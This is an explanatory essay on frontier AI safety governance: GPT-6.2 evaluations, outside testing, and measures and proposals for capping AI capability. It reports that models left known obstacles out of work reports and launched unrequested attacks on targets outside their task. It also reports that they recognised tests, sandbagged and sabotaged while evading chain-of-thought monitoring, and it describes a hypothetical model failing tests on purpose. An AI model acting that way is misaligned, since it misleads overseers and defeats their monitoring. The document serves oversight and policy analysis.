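OpenAI justified releasing GPT-6.2 by citing its safeguards, which the company called its strongest yet. At the High capability level for self-improvement, the *Preparedness Framework* requires only strong security, but OpenAI also added monitoring and alignment checks.

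*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's findings that both models behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI also found that they resisted jailbreaks less well, and it adjusted their refusals to compensate. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. These comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, so they do not show whether OpenAI solved the problem that held back GPT-6.1.

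Another problem is that Critical is the highest level on the scale. GPT-6.2 Astra seems to be moderately better at cyberattacks than its predecessor, but there is no higher level to assign it. The blogger suggests adding one. Without it, the framework has no further trigger for stronger safeguards as cyber abilities grow.

### Who checks the developers?

OpenAI does most of the testing itself but also invites outside testers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute and the independent evaluator Apollo Research tested the model's alignment. The institute also examined how easily people can monitor the model.

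Outside tests can produce different results from the developer's own. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and placed tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. In the British institute's simulations, however, a version of Astra without cyber classifiers completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Astra's higher rate may partly reflect greater ability, since a more capable model completes more of the attacks it starts. Even so, the British result makes it hard to assume that Astra would generally behave as it did in OpenAI's tests.

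SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, provides the clearest known example of an outside check that led to a change. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio got access to the model on 26 October, about three weeks before release. It tested several versions, including one with no biological safeguards and one with only the separate classifiers switched off.

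One test was whether the models would help someone evade the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. Without classifiers, earlier OpenAI models had refused every such request, but the new one refused only 2.1%. After SecureBio reported its early findings on 30 October, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused them all. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so ordinary users would probably not have noticed the gap. It could have mattered if someone had bypassed the classifiers, or if OpenAI had switched them off for a trusted customer.

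Other outside evaluators disagreed about how much the model had improved. Sequitur Research found large gains in biology, but OpenAI's own tests found little change, and SecureBio's results were mixed. On cybersecurity, the British institute placed the model at the frontier, while the security company Irregular saw no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. When evaluators disagree, the developer has to decide which result to act on. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leadership makes that decision.

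In September 2026 Anthropic promised to go further by accepting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee, so they could see training runs, internal use and unsuccessful tests. An evaluator with three weeks' access to a nearly finished model would miss most of this. It is unconfirmed whether any embedded evaluator has started work at either company.

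### Are the commitments strong enough?

Newman and colleagues argue that developers with a financial interest in releasing a model should not decide alone what is safe enough. Makers of food and medicines lost that role long ago. The researchers want governments, universities and public-interest groups to help both set and check the thresholds, which should include a margin for error. They doubt that the industry's joint bodies can do this, because the leading developers fund them almost entirely.

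The Dukakis Institute makes a similar complaint about Astra, that OpenAI both sets the "Critical" threshold and decides when a model has reached it. The institute proposes a shared register of the systems that have crossed significant thresholds, with the evidence and the required safeguards. It also credits OpenAI with disclosing facts against its own interest, which is probably the company's best reply. OpenAI announced that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, which a developer that wanted only to look safe would not have done.

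The wording of the thresholds leaves a lot to judgement. OpenAI does not define how many systems count as "many", or how much protection makes a target "hardened". It concluded that Astra was Critical by weighing benchmark scores and experts' assessments together, with no published pass mark. In August OpenAI used this latitude cautiously and tightened its controls before it was sure, but a company under more commercial pressure could use it to delay doing so.

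A less familiar weakness is that the safeguards themselves may not be specified in advance. According to the Carnegie primer, if-then commitments are partly meant to tell developers ahead of time what they will need and by when. OpenAI's framework left the safeguards for its Critical threshold to be specified later, so the company had to work out much of its response in the weeks when Astra was approaching that threshold. It is now preparing earlier for the equivalent threshold in biology by developing four scenarios to guide its safeguards.

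Safeguards can also weaken after developers adopt them. OpenAI relies partly on monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. When its testers told GPT-6 Astra to evade this monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. GPT-6.2 Astra evaded it even better in some tests. OpenAI replies that Astra mostly did this on instruction and breaks safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but accepts that it needs other ways to check alignment. The blogger thezvi sees no plan to repair the monitoring and expects that it will soon be of little use in the cases where it matters most.

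OpenAI has also begun to write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case would require the company to explain why its safeguards are sufficient, whereas a rating only establishes that safeguards are needed. But OpenAI describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

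In February 2026, Anthropic revised its policy and dropped its pledge to pause development when safeguards are inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The argument for this change is that less careful rivals could get ahead during a pause. That concern is serious, and it applies to any company's promise to stop.

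The change still removes the part of an if-then commitment that gives it force. If development can continue before the safeguards are ready, the threshold only lists safeguards the company would like to have. The exception also applies when competition is closest and a developer has the strongest reason to skimp on safeguards. Companies can pause without a binding pledge, as OpenAI did several times in 2026 and as Anthropic has done with some of its training. But OpenAI's longest pauses followed a breach, whereas a capability threshold is meant to make a developer stop before one happens.

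## How could a capability limit be measured?

Company thresholds such as OpenAI's Critical level leave a lot to each company's judgement. A limit shared by several developers needs a measure that gives comparable results for all of them. Ideally, the measure would also track dangerous abilities, developers would know its value before training a model, and outsiders could check it. The three main candidates are the amount of computing used in training, scores on tests of ability, and log-perplexity, which is a model's average error in predicting the next token of unseen text.

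### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that it takes to train a model. A developer can estimate it in advance. For a standard language model, the usual approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 stands for about two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 500 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would take

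6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is between the 10²⁵ operations at which EU law presumes a model poses systemic risk and the 10²⁶ at which California's SB 53 begins to apply.

Compute is fairly easy to compare between developers, and outsiders can check it. Suppose a company has 50,000 chips that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. In 90 days they can do about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, so an inspector who knows these figures can rule out a larger training run in that time. The inspector would need the company's records to tell whether the chips trained one large model or ten smaller ones.

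Compute is an unreliable measure of ability because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. If their improvements halved the requirement every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years and about 6 × 10²⁴ in four. The four-year figure is below both legal thresholds, although the model's abilities would be the same. Lawmakers could lower the thresholds over time, but they would have to guess how fast.

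Later training further weakens the link between training compute and capability. Developers first pre-train a model on a large amount of text, then use methods such as reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning and its ability to carry out tasks. This second stage can add a lot of ability with comparatively little compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released earlier the same year. GPT-5 was more capable on most tests, so a rule that ranked the two models by compute would probably have put them in the wrong order.

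California's law counts the operations in later training too, which stops a developer from splitting a run in two to stay under the threshold. But an operation used for reinforcement learning may add more ability than one used for pre-training. A count of training operations also leaves out the computing a model uses while it works on an answer, and some models do much better when they can work for longer.

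### Capability tests

A test of hacking or virology skills measures a dangerous ability much more directly than a count of the operations used in training. But testers need a model to test, so the result comes after at least some of the training. The result also depends heavily on how they set up the test.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation that runs it, scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that passes information to the model and carries out its moves. The lower score came from ARC Prize's standard harness, which works the same way for every developer's model. The other harness used features that OpenAI had designed for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task. If a rule had set a limit at 80%, Astra would have been under it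 with the standard harness and over it with the other.

Both scores are legitimate. The standard harness is the fairer way to compare two companies' models, but the higher score is the relevant one for a safety limit, because a person who wants to misuse a model will look for the best harness available. Even the higher score only shows what the model can do with the harnesses testers have tried so far.

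Testers also have to decide what counts as success. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ran from 11 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating, which means passing by exploiting a weakness in the test instead of doing the task. One reason to count cheating as failure is that a model that cheats has not shown that it can do the work. One reason to count it as success is that finding the weakness is itself a skill, and a worrying one in a hacking test. Anyone setting a limit on time horizons would have to decide beforehand how to count cheating, because the two estimates differ by a factor of nearly 25.

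Tests also become less reliable over time. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix faults in real software, and from August 2024 the industry used it widely to measure progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* calls the test "increasingly contaminated", meaning that models had seen some of the problems during training, and recommends a different one. OpenAI also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had faults that caused the test to reject correct solutions. Contamination raises scores and faulty marking lowers them, so a regulator couldn't simply correct the scores in one direction.

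### Models that recognise tests

A capable model may notice that someone is testing it, because test tasks tend to be tidier than real work and often have the same few formats. If it then does worse on purpose, testers will underestimate its ability. Suppose a model can complete 80% of the tasks in a hacking test, but recognises half of those as test tasks and deliberately fails them. It scores 40% and passes under a limit of 50%, so even an honest developer might report the wrong figure.

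OpenAI's Astra models have shown signs of recognising tests and, separately, have underperformed without being detected when testers asked them to. Neither finding means that the models hide abilities of their own accord. Still, The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects models to become more aware of testing and training as they improve, and current methods of auditing alignment to get worse.

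Testers can make their tasks more realistic, or briefly retrain the model on similar tasks to bring out abilities it isn't using, though both take time and money.

### Log-perplexity

Pachocki's alternative avoids tasks altogether. A language model predicts text one token at a time by giving a probability to every token that might come next. Log-perplexity measures how much probability it gave to the tokens that really did come next:

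L = −(1/N) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens),

where N is the number of tokens in the test text and log is the natural logarithm. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester does the same for each of the other tokens, takes the negative logarithms and averages them.

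If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average, L, is 0.77. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have an L of 0. Perplexity is e^L, or about 2.2 in this example.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, Pachocki argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from pre-training, which produces a very good predictor of text. Later methods such as reinforcement learning mainly bring out abilities the predictor already has. If so, the quality of the predictor should indicate how capable the finished systems can become, even before anyone knows which abilities to test for. He supports this argument with OpenAI's figures. The second column below is e^(−L), the typical probability (a geometric average) that the model gave to the correct token.

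| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Model | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 47% | A later model | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | None yet named | Further "transformative capabilities" expected, of an unknown kind |

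OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year. The Free Press Journal reports that after the company moved to the model at 0.76, answers to long-standing questions began arriving one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known in advance that these abilities would appear at these values.

The figures show that OpenAI's models became more capable as their log-perplexity fell, but the company was also improving its later training and its tools in those years, so the figures don't isolate the effect of lower log-perplexity. The range from 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation from a handful of models at one company, and nothing in the formula implies that new abilities appear at a typical probability of 50%.

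Log-perplexity has practical advantages. A developer can monitor it throughout training and stop a run when it reaches a limit. Developers can also forecast it fairly well. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final log-perplexity on OpenAI's internal code from smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. The measure also saturates more slowly than benchmarks do. Benchmarks from GPT-3's time were largely useless by GPT-4, as Pachocki points out, while log-perplexity still distinguishes between the newest models.

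It may also be less vulnerable to test awareness, since the tester measures the base model (the model after pre-training) and asks it only to predict text. A model that has not yet learned to pursue tasks seems unlikely to predict badly on purpose. This argument is plausible but needs testing on models close to the proposed limits.

### The tokeniser problem

Comparing the scores of models from two companies is harder than comparing two models from one company, because companies use different tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same text of 1,000 bytes (1,000 characters in plain English) equally well, each with a total error of 200 nats, the unit that natural logarithms give. The first model's tokeniser splits the text into 250 tokens and the second's into 333.

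| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Total error | 200 nats | 200 nats |
| Tokens | 250 | 333 |
| Log-perplexity | 200 / 250 = 0.80 | 200 / 333 = 0.60 |
| Bits per byte | 0.289 | 0.289 |

Under a limit of 0.70, the first company could carry on and the second would have to stop, although neither model is the better predictor. The last row removes the difference by dividing the total error by the length of the text, which does not depend on the tokeniser:

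bits per byte = 200 / (1,000 × ln 2) ≈ 0.289.

Dividing by ln 2 converts nats to bits. The result also explains why Pachocki calls a model a "compressor". With a suitable coding method, either model could compress the 1,000-byte text to about 289 bits, or 36 bytes.

David Manheim, co-author of *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, raised this problem on the day the essay appeared. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), he writes that Anthropic's tokeniser produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any fixed limit. Several OpenAI employees replied that they had made no specific proposal and that adjusting for tokenisers was easy. Manheim accepts that the wording allows an adjustment, but thinks a company that wants a common rule in good faith should not leave its rivals to explain why the rule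 needs correcting.

The employees are right about the arithmetic. Taylor and McCoy, in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, had already developed a way to compare models while correcting for their different tokenisers. Manheim's complaint about fairness is still reasonable, because OpenAI published its scores per token, and the limits people now discuss, such as 0.70, apply only to OpenAI's tokeniser and test text.

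### Whose text, and who checks?

Bits per byte corrects for differences between tokenisers, but other differences still affect the score. A model that trained mostly on code will predict code better than an equally capable model that trained mostly on books. A model will also do better on text it has already seen, or if the tester lets it read more of the preceding text before each prediction. Two companies that both report bits per byte could therefore get results that aren't comparable because they tested on different text.

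OpenAI's test text is a fixed sample of its own internal code, held back from training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Keeping the code private prevents other people's copies from entering the training data. But it also prevents outsiders from verifying the published scores, as the Turkish technology site Webtekno points out in *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*. Pachocki concedes that code is a poor guide to the general ability of older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3.

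Microsoft has shown that two companies can use the same test. With OpenAI's permission, it ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text and got a score of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two companies use the same tokeniser, so the scores are directly comparable. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, cautions that scores from different laboratories usually are not, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* also notes. He suggests that wider comparisons may need to use bits per byte and new test texts.

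An independent body could collect texts written after every model had finished training, keep them secret, and run each base model on them. Developers would have to trust that body with access to their base models, which are among their most valuable secrets.

### Does log-perplexity track dangerous abilities?

Pachocki lists four limitations of the measure, which Mint's *Explained* quotes at length. The first is the difficulty of comparing laboratories. The other three concern what the score means:

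- Log-perplexity does not correspond directly to any task that people care about.
- It leaves out progress made after pre-training. Step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its score.
- Nobody knows the lowest score that is possible, because some of any text is unpredictable.

It is hard to judge how large an advance each step represents, because the lowest possible score is unknown. Suppose it were 0.60. A fall from 0.91 to 0.89 would remove about 6% of the avoidable error, while an equal fall from 0.70 to 0.68 would remove 20%. If the minimum were 0.40, the second fall would remove only about 7%. Evenly spaced limits might therefore permit small advances at first and very large ones later.

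A more serious problem is that the score misses later progress, as OpenAI's own graph illustrates. The score hardly moved between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 nearly three years later, although the models' abilities rose greatly as OpenAI taught them to reason and to work as agents. A limit slightly below GPT-4's score would have allowed almost all of that progress. The score may have stayed flat partly because OpenAI changed tokenisers in that period. If it did not correct for the change, a tokeniser that produces fewer tokens would have made later models look worse than they were.

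In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress a limit of this kind would miss. He took 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and calculated the log-perplexity of their base models on web text, code and other material, corrected for tokenisers. He then fitted a linear formula that uses this log-perplexity and the release date to predict each finished model's score on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

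At a fixed log-perplexity, the index rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52% of the usual progress continued even when the base model was no better at predicting text. The margin of error is 35% to 75%. If the result also held for the leading companies, a limit on log-perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

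Ivanov doubts whether it would carry over, because the leading companies' models are not public and because a real limit would change how developers behave. If they could no longer improve their base models, they would put more money into later training, and progress under the limit might be faster than in his data. He does answer a different criticism, from the philosopher Toby Ord, that OpenAI's scores may have improved partly because newer models train on more code. Ivanov's main result stayed much the same whichever kind of text he used. His formula also accounted for 90% of the variation between models, so log-perplexity does seem to be informative about general ability when combined with a model's age.

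A measure of general ability can miss a specific danger, however. The models in *Deep Ignorance* that never learned about biological threats kept their general knowledge, so their average error on ordinary text would have revealed little about what was missing. A model that scores 0.80 could know a great deal of virology while one that scores 0.70 knows none. Testers could calculate the score on specialist text, much as Maiwald and colleagues tested how well protein models predicted viral sequences, but they would then need a separate limit for each subject.

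*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the more accurate of two models does not always have the lower, or better, perplexity. A more confident model gets a lower perplexity only if its accuracy has risen enough to match its confidence. For example, suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. The first assigns 80% probability to each of its answers and gets eight right, for an average log loss (the logarithm of perplexity) of 0.50. The second assigns 99.9% and gets nine right, but its one mistake raises its average log loss to 0.69.

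### Could a developer cheat?

Developers usually want good test scores, but a capability limit would give them a reason to want bad ones. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Manheim, thinks it would be easy to raise a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities its developer cares about. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z, however capable it is.

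A subtler trick would be to reserve 10% of the probability at every step for a token that never occurs in real text, and to ignore that token when using the model. Every real token would then get nine-tenths of its former probability, and the score would rise by

−ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105.

A model at 0.68 would appear to be at about 0.79, safely above a limit of 0.70, without losing any abilities. An inspector would notice this trick quickly, but only if they could examine the probabilities as well as the final score. Manheim agrees that deliberate sabotage is trivial, though he thinks log-perplexity is harder to manipulate than most alternatives. He also agrees with Stein-Perlman that limiting pre-training alone would not be enough.

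### Using the measures together

PYMNTS reports that Pachocki proposes limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" but has not set a first limit or a date. The choice of measure has become more urgent since OpenAI's leaders proposed requiring safeguards before each step up in intelligence (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

| | Training compute | Capability tests | Log-perplexity |
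|---|---|---|---|
| Can a developer know it before training? | Yes, approximately | No | Approximately, from smaller models |
| Can people compare developers? | Yes, for the most part | Only with the same tasks, harness and scoring rules | Only with the same text and a correction for tokenisers |
| Can outsiders check it? | Yes, with records of the chips and training runs | Yes, with access to the model without its safeguards | Yes, with access to the base model and text it has not seen |
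| Does it track dangerous abilities? | Loosely, and less over time | Directly, but it can miss some | It tracks general ability before later training |

Inspectors can use compute to identify the largest training runs before they start, so they know which ones to inspect. During a run, log-perplexity can show that the model is about to become a better predictor than any before it. The developer could then pause training while testers look for dangerous abilities, including ones that no earlier model had. The test results would determine whether training could continue.

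This arrangement would still miss a developer who took an old base model, well within the limit, and made it much more capable through later training or a better harness. That might take little compute, and the base model's log-perplexity would not change. Only new capability tests would reveal the difference, so a shared rule would have to require them after each major round of later training as well as after pre-training.

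## Should there be a limit on how capable AI becomes?

Even with a perfect measure, people would still have to decide whether to set a limit and where. By late 2026 the proposals in the United States ranged from no binding limit to a permanent ban on superintelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that a limit would restrict, both wanted something in between.

### No binding limit

President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports. He expects it to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution. But he uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so he may not have meant systems far more capable than people.

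His other argument is about rivalry. "Whoever wins AI, wins", he said that month, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article that collects objections to the companies' plans. The administration intervenes when it chooses, as when it shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, but it has kept companies' lasting commitments, such as those in the White House Accord, voluntary.

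Some people in the industry agree with him. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in September that laboratories should police themselves, without anyone's permission or a cartel. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, complains that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote pages about aligning AI without addressing how to align the officials who would have the power to stop it.

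Le Pogam has a point because officials who can halt a model can also use that power to punish a company. This is a real concern, since the criteria for the nineteen-day shutdown were secret. But the government already had the power it used then, so his objection supports published criteria and quick appeals more than it supports having no limit.

### Common limits that can rise

Under Pachocki's proposal of 22 November, developers would agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before passing it. According to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, he thinks AI could produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and that AI progress might then outpace improvements in monitoring.

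In the passage Manheim quotes, Pachocki's example of a suitable achievement is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI's newest models can sometimes evade this monitoring. Pachocki also wants developers to agree, before they first use such models, on how to evaluate them and look for holes in their safety cases.

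Sam Altman endorsed the idea at once. Eight days later, he and Greg Brockman proposed two principles based on it in *People must remain in control of the future*. The first is that there should be limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that these limits can rise as safety techniques and human capabilities improve. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. For the first threshold, OpenAI would focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

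OpenAI wants the limits to be shared because caution puts a company at a disadvantage when it acts alone. When OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, it did not know whether other laboratories were working to comparable standards.

A shared limit removes the penalty for caution, but it gives every participant a reason to cheat, since the one that secretly passes the limit gains the most. Developers could easily falsify log-perplexity, the measure OpenAI favours, if nobody inspected their models. OpenAI has not said who would inspect the models, who would decide that developers had reached the milestone, or what would happen to a company that ignored the limit. It accepts that interpreting the standards will take judgement. If developers did the judging, they would face the same conflict of interest as with company thresholds.

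### Does OpenAI's argument work?

OpenAI's argument for the first principle has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI may become so capable that people cannot understand it.
2. People may be unable to control something they cannot understand, even if it is perfectly aligned with them.
3. People should stay in control of their future.
4. There should therefore be limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people.

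Few people who expect superintelligence would dispute the first premise. The second is harder to assess because "understand" has more than one meaning. People can control some things without knowing how they work. For example, a patient who knows nothing about surgery can still refuse an operation, though they need to know roughly what it is for and what may go wrong.

Suppose an AI system proposes a new way to run a country's electricity grid. The energy minister can approve or reject the plan, but if nobody can tell what it would do, her decision is little better than a guess. If the country adopts the plan and, ten years later, nobody can run the grid without the system, switching it off is no longer realistic. People would still have the formal power to decide, but they would have lost most of the control it is supposed to give them.

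The claim about perfect alignment conflicts with Uuk and colleagues' view that robust alignment is enough for control. If people intended to stay in control, a system that did exactly what they intended would stop when told to and explain its plans as well as it could.

OpenAI could answer that nobody would be able to verify that a system was perfectly aligned if nobody understood it. It could also answer that a system might give people everything they want while making all the important decisions itself. The first answer is better, because a government has to act on what it can verify. The second depends on how much people value deciding for themselves, compared with getting good results. OpenAI's leaders value deciding for themselves highly, and write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

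The conclusion still doesn't follow from the premises unless we also assume that people can enforce a limit, that the limit wouldn't simply give the lead to someone who ignores it, and that the delay would do less harm than the risk it avoids. The word "may" in the premises means that loss of control is only a possibility. That possibility doesn't justify every sacrifice, though it justifies more caution when the loss would be permanent.

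The phrase "relative to people" is also ambiguous. OpenAI would let the limits rise as human capabilities grow. If those capabilities include what people can do with AI tools, each better model would help raise the limit for the next one. If they don't, the limit would hardly rise for this reason, because unaided human ability changes slowly. Log-perplexity can't resolve this because it measures the model, not the gap between the model and its supervisors.

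OpenAI's argument is therefore a good reason not to build systems that people cannot monitor, but it gives little guidance about where the limit should be. Someone who accepts all three premises and doubts that monitoring will ever catch up should favour a ban.

### A legislated pace

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that developers must improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. He was reacting partly to the acceleration in AI progress since the summer. He proposed embedding evaluators at every company, having democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace, and coordinating with China on safety while keeping export controls.

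On 30 November, the same day as Altman and Brockman's statement, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law with five elements. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes them in some detail:

1. Developers would assess a new frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security when they begin to train it or use it internally, as well as at release, and report serious incidents.
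2. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, much as banks admit supervisors.
4. A much more capable new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build its successors.
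5. Regulators would block models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match.

The law would apply only to frontier companies. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power and wants a qualified agency to set the thresholds, but he doesn't say what they should be. He thinks compliance should be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine, because one company that breaks the rules could endanger the public.

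The fifth element is close to a legally binding version of OpenAI's second principle. The fourth is new, and it is milder than a limit in that it would slow development but never stop it. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from accelerating.

He still calls a pause or halt "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely. He feels the harm of delay personally because his father died of a disease that researchers cured a few years later.

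Objecting that a pause is infeasible is different from objecting that it is undesirable. In June, Anthropic supported a pause if well-resourced laboratories in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026), which suggests that feasibility was then the main obstacle. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, asks Amodei to state whether he would want an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. He also finds no explanation of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or how it would find out if that belief was wrong. Both points are fair, because Amodei has promised to stop if he changes his mind, and that promise depends on his being able to tell if he is wrong.

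### What a waiting period would do

The waiting period is aimed at recursive self-improvement. Amodei accepts that people will use AI to help develop AI, but he thinks it would be dangerous for any company to let a model build its successor without human involvement. The wait would give researchers time to study the new model before it influenced the next one.

Suppose a laboratory takes 120 days to produce each generation of models, and that only the newest model can do the work. With a wait of w days, the number of generations a year is

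G = 365 / (120 + w).

This gives 3.0 generations without a wait and 1.7 with a wait of 90 days. In practice a laboratory would not stand idle. Its staff would go on working, and they could use older models whose waiting periods had ended. If work during the wait continues at a fraction r of full speed, the formula becomes

G = 365 / (120 + w(1 − r)).

There is some evidence about r. According to Freedom Bunker, METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that perhaps 80% of the speedup came from AI doing AI research. If the earlier speed was 1 and the present speed is 2, the speed without AI's contribution would be about 1.2, so r would be about 0.6. This figure is rough and relies on a second-hand report, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

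| Waiting period | Generations a year if only the newest model can do the work | Generations a year if work continues at 60% of full speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 14 days | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 60 days | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 90 days | 1.7 | 2.3 |

The proposed law would slow this laboratory by between a sixth and two-fifths, while Anthropic's 14-day trial would slow it by at most a tenth.

The wait would matter more if AI made each cycle much shorter. If a cycle took 30 days and depended completely on the newest model, the laboratory would produce 12 generations a year without a wait but only 3 with a 90-day wait. A fixed wait would greatly slow runaway development while barely affecting slow development, which is what Amodei wants from it. But if older models could do the work at 60% of full speed, they would finish the next generation in 50 days, before the newest model's wait was over,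 and the laboratory would produce about 7 generations a year. Researchers would still have 90 days to study each model before it did research, but by then there would be newer models to study.

Counting generations also leaves out how large each step is. A developer could respond by making fewer, bigger improvements, or by splitting a big one into steps too small to count as "much more capable". Safety research would be exempt from the wait, which is sensible, but someone would have to decide whether that includes methods that make a model more useful by making it follow instructions more reliably.

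*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's trial applies to each newly trained model that "advances the frontier". The company calls its voluntary measures experiments and has not promised to keep them. The two-week wait may also be too short to find much, and OpenAI missed warnings before the Hugging Face breach, which shows that time alone is not enough. A wait helps only if someone is required to examine the model during it and has the authority to extend it. Amodei would let a qualified agency extend the version required by law.

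Anthropic has also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the weights from theft and improve the model's alignment. The National reports Amodei as saying that no security incident prompted the delay and that the company will extend it if progress is unsatisfactory. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and will move more than 100 others.

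Six weeks is about a third of the 120-day cycle in the example. Amodei calls the delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. However, it happens only once, and Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market flotation had already told investors of a delay of more than a month in late October. One critic on social media accused the company of missing its schedule and presenting the delay as restraint. Outsiders can't rule that out, though the company had already given protection of the weights as the reason in its prospectus.

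### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had rules and a review process in place.

The department would monitor frontier systems and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Removing capabilities would limit the model itself, but it would have the weaknesses that researchers have found in existing removal methods. People who broke or evaded the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill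 to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution.

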